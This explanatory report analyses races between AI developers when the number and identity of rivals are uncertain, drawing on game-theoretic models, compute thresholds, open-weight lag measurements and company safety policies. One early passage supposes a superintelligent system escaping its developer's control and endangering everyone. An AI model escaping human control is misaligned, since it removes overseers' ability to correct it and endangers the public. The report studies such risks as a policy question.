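# Racing to powerful AI when the number and identity of rivals are uncertain

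## What is a race against rivals who cannot be counted?

An AI race is a competition between developers to be the first to build very powerful artificial intelligence. A developer is any company, state or other group trying to build such a system, and its rivals are the other developers. The system could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond them. Economists, philosophers and the AI companies themselves worry about such races because a developer that fears losing may skip tests and precautions it would otherwise take.

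Most formal models of the race fix the list of competitors in advance. In the model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which much of the later work cites, every developer knows how many others are competing. Several recent models have just two firms, each aware of the other. Real developers have no such list, and a suspected rival may be working in secret, may have given up, or may never have existed. Game theorists use the term "population uncertainty" for situations in which players do not know how many others are in the game. They have studied it mostly outside AI, for instance through Poisson games, in which the number of players varies at random around a known average.

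### Speed against safety

Careful development takes longer because it uses staff and money that could have gone into a less constrained system that was ready sooner. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the extra work includes curating data, testing the system during and after development, studying its likely effects on society, and sometimes doing original research to make sure it is reliable. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early formal model, represents this trade-off with two numbers, a cost and a speed. Developers must complete a fixed number of steps to win. A safe developer pays the cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids the cost and moves at some speed greater than 1.

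Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave up some speed for safety in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Its share price rose about 7% when the market opened, so a delay need not cost a company money immediately. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something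 going seriously wrong.

How much a developer loses by delaying depends on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues name the usual commercial advantages: patents or trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. Between states, the advantage may be larger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the belief that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, because AI that improves AI might quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one. But nobody knows whether the first developer would gain so much. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which by some accounts is often worth more than going first, and spies might make any lead short-lived. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves the matter open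 by treating the winner's advantage as a number between 0 (no advantage) and 1 (winner takes all).

The loser of an ordinary patent race loses only the patent, but the loser of an AI race may also suffer from the winner's mistakes, since a superintelligent system that escaped its developer's control would endanger everyone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a disaster permanently ends every firm's profits, whoever caused it. *To regulate or not* assumes the opposite, that the risk is personal and falls only on developers who cut corners. A careful developer is safe from disaster if the risk is personal, but if everyone shares the risk, somebody else's system can still ruin it. Shared risk therefore gives a developer a reason to want its rivals to slow down, and also a reason to question what its own caution achieves.

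Heads of AI companies have publicly voiced the first of these wishes. Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would call for a pause if every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so." Amodei agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### The vocabulary of games

Game theory is the mathematical study of games, which are situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do. The participants are called players. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. When chance affects the outcome, the expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

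A simple example shows how these terms fit together, using numbers invented for this report to keep the arithmetic easy. Two developers are racing, and each knows about the other. Each can work carefully, which guarantees that its AI is safe, or rush, which makes its AI safe with probability 0.7. A rushing developer always finishes before a careful one, and two developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win. Winning with a safe AI is worth 1 to a developer, and any other outcome, whether defeat or disaster, is worth 0.

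If both work carefully, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If both rush, each has half of 0.7, or 0.35. A developer that rushes against a careful one gets 0.7 and leaves the other with nothing. Rushing is therefore better whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to rush, although both would do better if both were careful. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. It becomes a race to the bottom when developers keep cutting safety in response to each other's cuts.

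The race is also a contest, a game in which players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. Models that follow a race over time also need a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives given that it has not yet happened. At a constant hazard of 2% a month, the chance of getting through a year without disaster is about 79%. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard depends only on the most advanced firm, so a firm in second place cannot lower it by stopping. The hazard falls to zero once every firm stops, because the model assumes that danger comes from developing new technology, not from using what exists. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) changes this last assumption, so that systems that are ahead of safety research stay dangerous during a pause until the research catches up.

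### What a developer may not know

Companies have made their safety policies depend on what rivals do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training any model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the situation has changed.

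The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how much a developer may need to know about its rivals to apply such a policy. For its most capable models, Anthropic commits to delay, as far as safety requires, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained; Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions. Both conditions concern every competitor, so a single unnoticed project could make either one false. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

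A developer in this position may not know several things, which are easily confused with one another. The most obvious is the number of rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. That count is six years old and includes only the projects the surveyors found. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI but gives no figure.

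A developer may know that a rival exists without knowing who is behind it or what they want. China is the usual example. American politicians and executives often speak of a race with China, but Rendall and colleagues see little in its public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the talk of a race takes hold. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no rival is certain to race and that restraint by one side makes the other substantially less likely to race. Game theorists call the features of a player that affect how it plays, such as its aims or its willingness to take risks, its type. A rival's identity is useful mainly as a clue to its type. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm must consider that the other may be a type that never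 stops, whatever anyone else does.

Uncertainty about a rival's capability is separate from uncertainty about its intentions. A spy satellite can photograph missiles, but it cannot show how good a laboratory's researchers or training methods are. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about how strong the same rival is.

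Rivals' progress is also uncertain, since a highly capable rival may have started late and a weaker one may be nearly finished. Over the last weekend of November 2026, rumours spread through the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and Nolan reported that some experts thought them exaggerated, so competitors had to decide for themselves how seriously to take them. Progress is hard to judge partly because companies have models in-house before the public sees them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay before such hidden capabilities come to light makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

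Where developers think they stand in the race may also affect how many risks they take. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Those participants knew their position, but a developer that doesn't know its own could act as if it were behind when it is ahead.

### One rival, or none

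The small race above changes character if one developer does not know whether the other exists. Write p for the chance that it does. The rival, if there is one, rushes; it beats a careful developer for certain and a rushing one half the time. The developer's expected payoffs, again the text's own calculation, are these:

| The developer's choice | No rival | A rival, which rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 1 | 0 |
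| Rush | 0.7 | 0.35 |

Careful work is worth 1 − p on average, because it succeeds only if there is no rival. Rushing is worth 0.7(1 − p) + 0.35p, which comes to 0.7 − 0.35p. Rushing is the better choice when

0.7 − 0.35p > 1 − p,

that is, when p is greater than 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46.

A developer that puts the chance of a rival at 50% will therefore rush, even though half the time it will have no rival. In those cases it runs a 30% risk of disaster that careful work would have removed. Rushing raises its expected payoff only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.525, but puts everyone else at much greater risk. Suppose that a rushing rival's AI also fails 30% of the time. The overall probability of disaster is then 15% if the developer works carefully, because only the rival can cause one, and 30% if the developer rushes.

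The threshold of 0.46 depends on other things that a developer may not know. In the example, a rival's safe victory is worth no more to the developer than disaster. A developer that valued such a victory half as much as its own would rush only if p exceeded about 0.63, and one that did not care who won would have no reason to rush. A stronger rival also weakens the case for rushing. If the developer could beat it only a quarter of the time by rushing, and never by careful work, the threshold would again be about 0.63. Rushing gains nothing against a rival too far ahead to catch, or against one so far behind that careful work would win anyway.

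The first of three questions is whether uncertainty about rivals makes developers more or less careful. In the example, it can do either. A developer that knew it had a rival would rush. If the same developer thinks there is a 40% chance that it has a rival, it works carefully. At 50%, it rushes, even when it is alone.

The second concerns the value of monitoring, which may benefit a developer without making others safer. If the chance of a rival is 50%, a developer that could learn whether a rival exists before choosing would raise its expected payoff from 0.525 to 0.675, and the probability of disaster would fall from 30% to 15%. If the chance is 40%, the same knowledge would raise the developer's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.74, but the probability of disaster would stay at 12%.

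The last question is whether agreements to slow down can hold. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies declared that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. A restraint agreement is a deal in which developers slow or stop on condition that others do the same. Two developers who know of each other would both gain from one, since each would expect 0.5 instead of 0.35. But either could get 0.7 by cheating if the other did not notice in time. Even if the members trusted each other completely, an outsider that rushed would beat them all. Outsiders are developers that are not party to the deal, and the members may not suspect that they exist.

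## How well can AI developers count their rivals today?

In late 2026, a developer can easily name its best-known rivals. In October, three American companies were almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI, the non-profit institute that produces the index, also produces many of the public counts of AI models, chips and data centres.

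Other lists are a little longer. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. In September 2026, Epoch AI was estimating the computing power of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Its *Leading AI companies* page also includes an October report on six leading firms in China. Together, the two lists would make eleven, but they have no common standard for "leading".

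### Counting by compute

Regulators prefer a standard they can write into law, and have mostly chosen training compute, the number of basic arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks.

Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level in a list that runs to about mid-2025. By the text's count, they came from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22 models. The 2020 survey found far more projects, 72, because it looked for organisations that aimed to build AGI, whatever their computing power.

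There is a forecast, but no recent count, of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI placed above this threshold was Grok-3, in February 2025. Three months later, Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Both forecasts are of models, and one developer may own several. Epoch also found that in a typical year only about three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run of their time.

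Most developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch often has to infer it from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold.

### How far behind are the followers?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. These open-weight releases give newcomers a starting point they did not have to pay for. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long only a few developers have a given level of capability.

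In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its capabilities index. For cybersecurity alone, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry used a special version of that index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests.

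| What was compared | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, China) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General capability, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity (GLM-5.3, China) | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
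| Cybersecurity (GLM-5.2, China) | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |

How far open models appear to lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on longer exercises. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be the better guide.

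The measured gap also depends on the date. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. It was 93 days behind on 3 December only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. All these figures measure the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and the follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's current level.

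### Cheaper training, more entrants

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish warned a threshold of 10²⁶ could therefore miss some very capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June.

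"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A simple calculation, the text's own, shows what that rate would do to the number of possible entrants. If a level of capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, then after t years it takes

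10²⁶ / 6ᵗ FLOP.

The requirement falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and below 10²⁵ after roughly 15 months. At least 12 developers had trained a model on that scale by mid-2025. A level that only a few companies can afford now could therefore be affordable to a dozen or more in little over a year.

This assumes that the newcomers learn the better algorithms, which the leaders may keep secret. Newcomers might also gain less from these algorithms than the leaders do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In the article's invented example, one technique raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If real techniques behave like this, the average rate of progress among the largest developers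 overstates how quickly entry becomes easier for small ones.

The leaders also use the better algorithms, and have more compute to run them on. Better algorithms therefore let more developers reach a given level of capability without necessarily bringing any of them closer to the leaders. A developer that fears losing the race needs to watch the rivals who could overtake it, but one that fears a disaster from any sufficiently powerful system has to count everyone who can reach the dangerous level, including those who get there a year after the leaders.

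### Rivals out of sight

AI companies have better models than the ones they sell. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The chart included an unreleased model from November. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's chart, saying that "labs rarely share this kind of data". It included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

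An unreleased internal model changes how close a known rival is to winning, though not the number of rivals. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached their scores earlier in private, in which case Kimi K3.1 Pro was more than 93 days behind the best existing model. Moonshot may also have had a better model in-house. Both charts were voluntary, and other developers have no duty to publish their own. In its September proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledged that the public cannot see what goes on inside AI companies.

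A start-up may be missing from the list. In January 2026 a small American company, Arcee AI, began releasing versions of a model with 400 billion parameters. Raschka, who follows such releases closely, wrote in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) that the company had not been "on my radar" until then. Arcee became visible because it published its model. Epoch searches recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads, so it would miss a company that trained a model and told nobody. Epoch thinks that the very largest models usually become public knowledge and that smaller ones are easier to miss. But some frontier models now need only moderate amounts of compute, so they could be missed too.

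Even developers that release models reveal less about how they made them. Of the 95 notable models that appeared in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or training data. Rivals can test a released model but have little information for predicting the next one.

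A secret government project would be even harder to find, since a state doesn't need customers, investors or a place on a leaderboard. Governments have also feared secret projects that turned out to be weak, as the Allies did with the German atomic bomb programme. An AI project would need chips, which leave some trace. About 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

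That sum could pay for a serious competitor. Epoch estimates that the largest known data centre cost about $35 billion and has as much computing power as about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which works out to $50,000 per chip, including buildings and equipment. At that price, $3 billion would buy 60,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and training uses 40% of that, together they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 48 days. This report's rough calculation assumes that one developer gathered all the chips in one place, but the trade data does not show who has them.

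### The DeepSeek surprise

The best-known recent surprise came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not been hiding. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that, like OpenAI's o1, worked through problems step by step before answering. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether powerful AI would need so many chips.

Yet DeepSeek had published V3, the model underneath R1, in December. On SemiAnalysis's average of several tests, scaled so that the best result of the period was 100, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. Anybody who read the rankings could have known that DeepSeek was close. Most people knew that DeepSeek existed but misjudged how capable and efficient it was.

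Epoch's compute estimates for DeepSeek's previous model, V2, had already hinted at that efficiency. Judging by its test scores, V2 appeared to have taken 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but it took 1.0 × 10²⁴. No DeepSeek model appears on Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer that used that threshold to count its rivals would have left out DeepSeek, the company that startled the industry.

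Estimates conflict on how close DeepSeek came. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. By Raschka's measure, however, R1 was 130 days behind, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 six months earlier and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

### Is China in the same race?

Including six leading Chinese firms changes any count of rivals substantially, but they belong in it only if they are pursuing the same goal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to be first to superintelligence, and official policy partly supports this view. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 focuses on getting the economy to use AI. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

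Giving models away also suggests that a company doesn't expect the first superintelligence to win everything, since a company that did would have good reason to keep its best models private. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* offers a commercial explanation for the release of Kimi K3's weights. Publishing them could help Moonshot spread the model far beyond its own data centres and compete with American companies that keep theirs private.

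However, some Chinese executives have openly named the same goal as their American counterparts. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Publishing a model's weights does not prove a lack of ambition either. A company in second place gives up little by releasing a model that is already behind, and doing so attracts users, brings in outside improvements and pushes down its rivals' prices. The company could then stop publishing once it took the lead.

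Chinese developers have also kept up a fast pace. In May 2026, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a competitive new model, as Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In October, Epoch still measured a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate. But speed is weak evidence about a developer's aims, because a company that only wanted to sell software would also try to improve quickly.

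Sources disagree about how close Chinese AI models are to American ones. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. According to Fudan's summary of the *AI Index*, Chinese and American models have repeatedly traded the lead since early 2025. The United States has a clearer advantage in hardware, where Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

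There is therefore a stronger case that some Chinese companies are racing than that the Chinese government is. An American developer could reasonably treat Alibaba as a rival for superintelligence without concluding that the Chinese state has a crash programme to build it. A Chinese company that does not aim to build superintelligence can still bring new rivals into the race by publishing a strong model that others build on.

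### Who counts as capable?

Outsiders can count released models from known companies well, because they can test them. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, examined GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Outsiders know much less about unreleased models, quiet start-ups, state projects and the owners of smuggled chips.

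Testing is becoming less dependable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Pretraining charts can't replace tests because, as Kaplan explains, they show how well a model compresses text and leave out the later stage of training that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Two models could look identical on the chart and differ greatly in what they can do.

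Before counting its rivals, a developer has to decide which skill matters, what level of it is dangerous or decisive, and how soon a rival must be able to reach that level. Anthropic's policy, for example, depends on competitors that have a highly capable model or "soon" will. If Anthropic's best public model set the standard, and the lags in the table were a fair guide to the time needed to catch up, the count on 3 December would have depended on the meaning of "soon". Moonshot, at 93 days, would have just missed a cutoff of three months (about 91 days), while a six-month cutoff would have included both Moonshot and Amazon. If cybersecurity were the standard, with October's lag of six to seven months, even the best open-weight developer might not have qualified.

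## What does a known number of rivals do to safety?

Suppose every developer knew exactly how many rivals it had. In several formal models, more rivals lead to fewer precautions, but in another, two developers are more dangerous than three or ten. In the most widely cited model, the effect of more rivals depends on what developers know about their own and each other's abilities.

### A race that the highest score wins

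*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n developers competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers never finish their systems, so their safety levels make no difference. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a developer gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the developer does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

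The number μ is the capability weight. Abandoning all precautions adds only 1 to a developer's score, so if μ is 10, most gaps in capability are too wide to close by taking risks. If μ is 0.1, any developer can overtake any other by being slightly less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it completely safe.

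Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. In the no-information case, developers do not know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since all developers know the same things, they all choose the same safety level in the equilibrium studied, and each of the n developers has a 1/n chance of winning.

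To find that safety level, consider a developer that lowers its own by a small amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es. The expected gain is therefore εes/μ. But the developer has also made its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

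es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, everyone chooses complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

More rivals reduce what a developer loses by cutting corners, but not what it gains. A developer with one chance in five of winning has less to fear from its own AI than a developer with one chance in two. The gain is unchanged because every capability is equally likely, so the chance of being just behind the best rival is the same whatever that rival's capability. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two developers both choose complete safety, while five each choose a safety level of 0.4.

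### What developers know about capability

With private information, each developer knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. Strong developers can afford to be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones need to take risks. The equilibrium safety level is

s(x) = x/k, where k = 1 + e(n − 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Any developer with a capability of at least k is completely safe. The most capable developer always wins, so the probability of disaster depends on how capable the best of the n turns out to be. It is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is less than k, and (k/μ)ⁿ/(n + 1) otherwise.

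With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under s − Δ, whereas losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, that is, s ≤ Δ/e.

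The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its advantage Δ is at least e. Averaging over all possible values of Δ gives a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is less than e. When μ is larger than e, the formula has an added term, + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

The table shows the probability of disaster for two and five developers with an enmity of 0.5, which means each developer values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. The percentages are this report's own calculations from the published formulas.

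| What developers know | μ = 1, two developers | μ = 1, five developers | μ = 5, two developers | μ = 5, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether private or public information is safer depends on μ and e. Public information can be safer when capability matters little, as in the μ = 1 columns, but private information is safer when capability matters more.

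### When more developers make the race safer

Adding developers never reduces the danger in either the no-information or the public-information case. With public information, this is because the leader's average advantage shrinks as the number of developers grows. With n developers it is μ/(n + 1), which for μ = 5 falls from 1.67 with two developers to 0.83 with five. In the example, the leader takes some risk whenever its advantage is less than 0.5. By the text's calculation, that happens in 19% of races between two developers and 41% of races between five.

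With private information, adding rivals has two opposing effects on safety. It makes each developer less careful. In the example, a developer facing one rival chooses complete safety if its capability is at least 1.5, but a developer facing four does so only if its capability is at least 3. But the best of five developers is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and highly capable developers take few risks. When μ = 5, the winner falls short of complete safety in 9% of races between two developers, and its average risk of disaster in those races is one in three. With five developers, these figures fall to 7.8% and one in six, so the overall probability of disaster falls from 3% to 1.3%.

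The benefit disappears as more developers join. With the same values, the probability of disaster is lowest with four developers, at 1.25%. It rises to 4.8% with eight, which is higher than with two, and to 17% with ten. The benefit also occurs only in races that are already fairly safe. At an enmity of 0.5, five developers are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, and at that threshold the probability of disaster is about 5% with either number. These figures are also the text's own.

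In this model, a newcomer improves safety only because it might be more capable than every existing developer. Splitting a company in two would not obviously have that effect, since both halves would draw on the same researchers and ideas. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to merge. They think splitting developers up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

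### If any developer can cause the disaster

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about larger numbers of rivals. In this model, n developers choose how loosely to restrict a new technology. Beyond some unknown level of looseness, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the least careful developer determines the risk for all. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a developer's chance of winning it.

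A lone developer has nobody to beat, so it has no reason to take risks. A second developer creates that reason, but it weakens as more join. When n developers are equally strong, one that loosens its restrictions slightly raises its chance of winning by an amount proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The gain shrinks because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the result when there are more rivals to beat. The harm a developer would suffer in a catastrophe hardly changes, because it would die regardless of how many others did.

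In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness. The probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then

1 / [1 + n²(1 + w/n) / ((n − 1)αw)],

where w is the value of the prize compared with the harm of a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly looser restrictions improve the odds of winning. With w = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives 42% for two developers, 32% for five and 21% for ten. The two developers accept a 42% risk of catastrophe even though each considers it ten times as bad as the prize is good.

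Polborn and Armstrong's group disagree because they make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong's no-information race, a developer that cuts corners endangers itself only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, so they reduce the expected harm from its recklessness, while the gain stays the same. In Polborn's model, a developer's system can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins the prize, so more rivals leave the expected harm almost unchanged and shrink the gain. Armstrong's assumption suits a race in which the first powerful AI ends the competition, perhaps because its owner can stop everyone else. Polborn's is closer to today's market, where several companies run their most capable systems at the same time.

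Polborn's result requires that no developer value the prize more than it fears the catastrophe, and it describes only the safest equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium too for every developer to be completely reckless, because one developer's caution achieves nothing if the others take no care. The result also holds the most reckless developer's motives fixed as the field grows, although a newcomer may be more reckless than anyone already there. With w = 0.1 and α = 3, two developers run a 6.7% risk of catastrophe. Adding a third like them lowers the risk to 6.1%, but adding one that values the prize three times as much raises it to 15%, by the text's calculation.

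### One unsafe developer is enough

Developers in Polborn's model can loosen their restrictions gradually, whereas those in *To regulate or not* either follow safety rules or ignore them. A developer that ignores the rules always finishes ahead of those that follow them. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than work out their best strategy.

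Write v for the speed of an unsafe developer compared with a safe one, and p for the probability that it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. When the prize is close and much larger than the income to be made along the way, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe, provided that

p > 1 − 1/v.

The number of developers does not appear in this condition. But safe behaviour spreads through imitation only if

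p > 1 − 1/(nHₙv), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, developers are better off all being safe whenever the risk of a setback exceeds 33%. But imitation leads to safety only when the risk exceeds 78% with two developers in each race, or 94% with five. Between 33% and the higher threshold, all would gain from safety, but unsafe development takes over. Adding developers widens this range because a larger group is more likely to include at least one that cuts corners, and that developer takes the whole prize. The thresholds stay the same if the setback also harms the other developers in the race.

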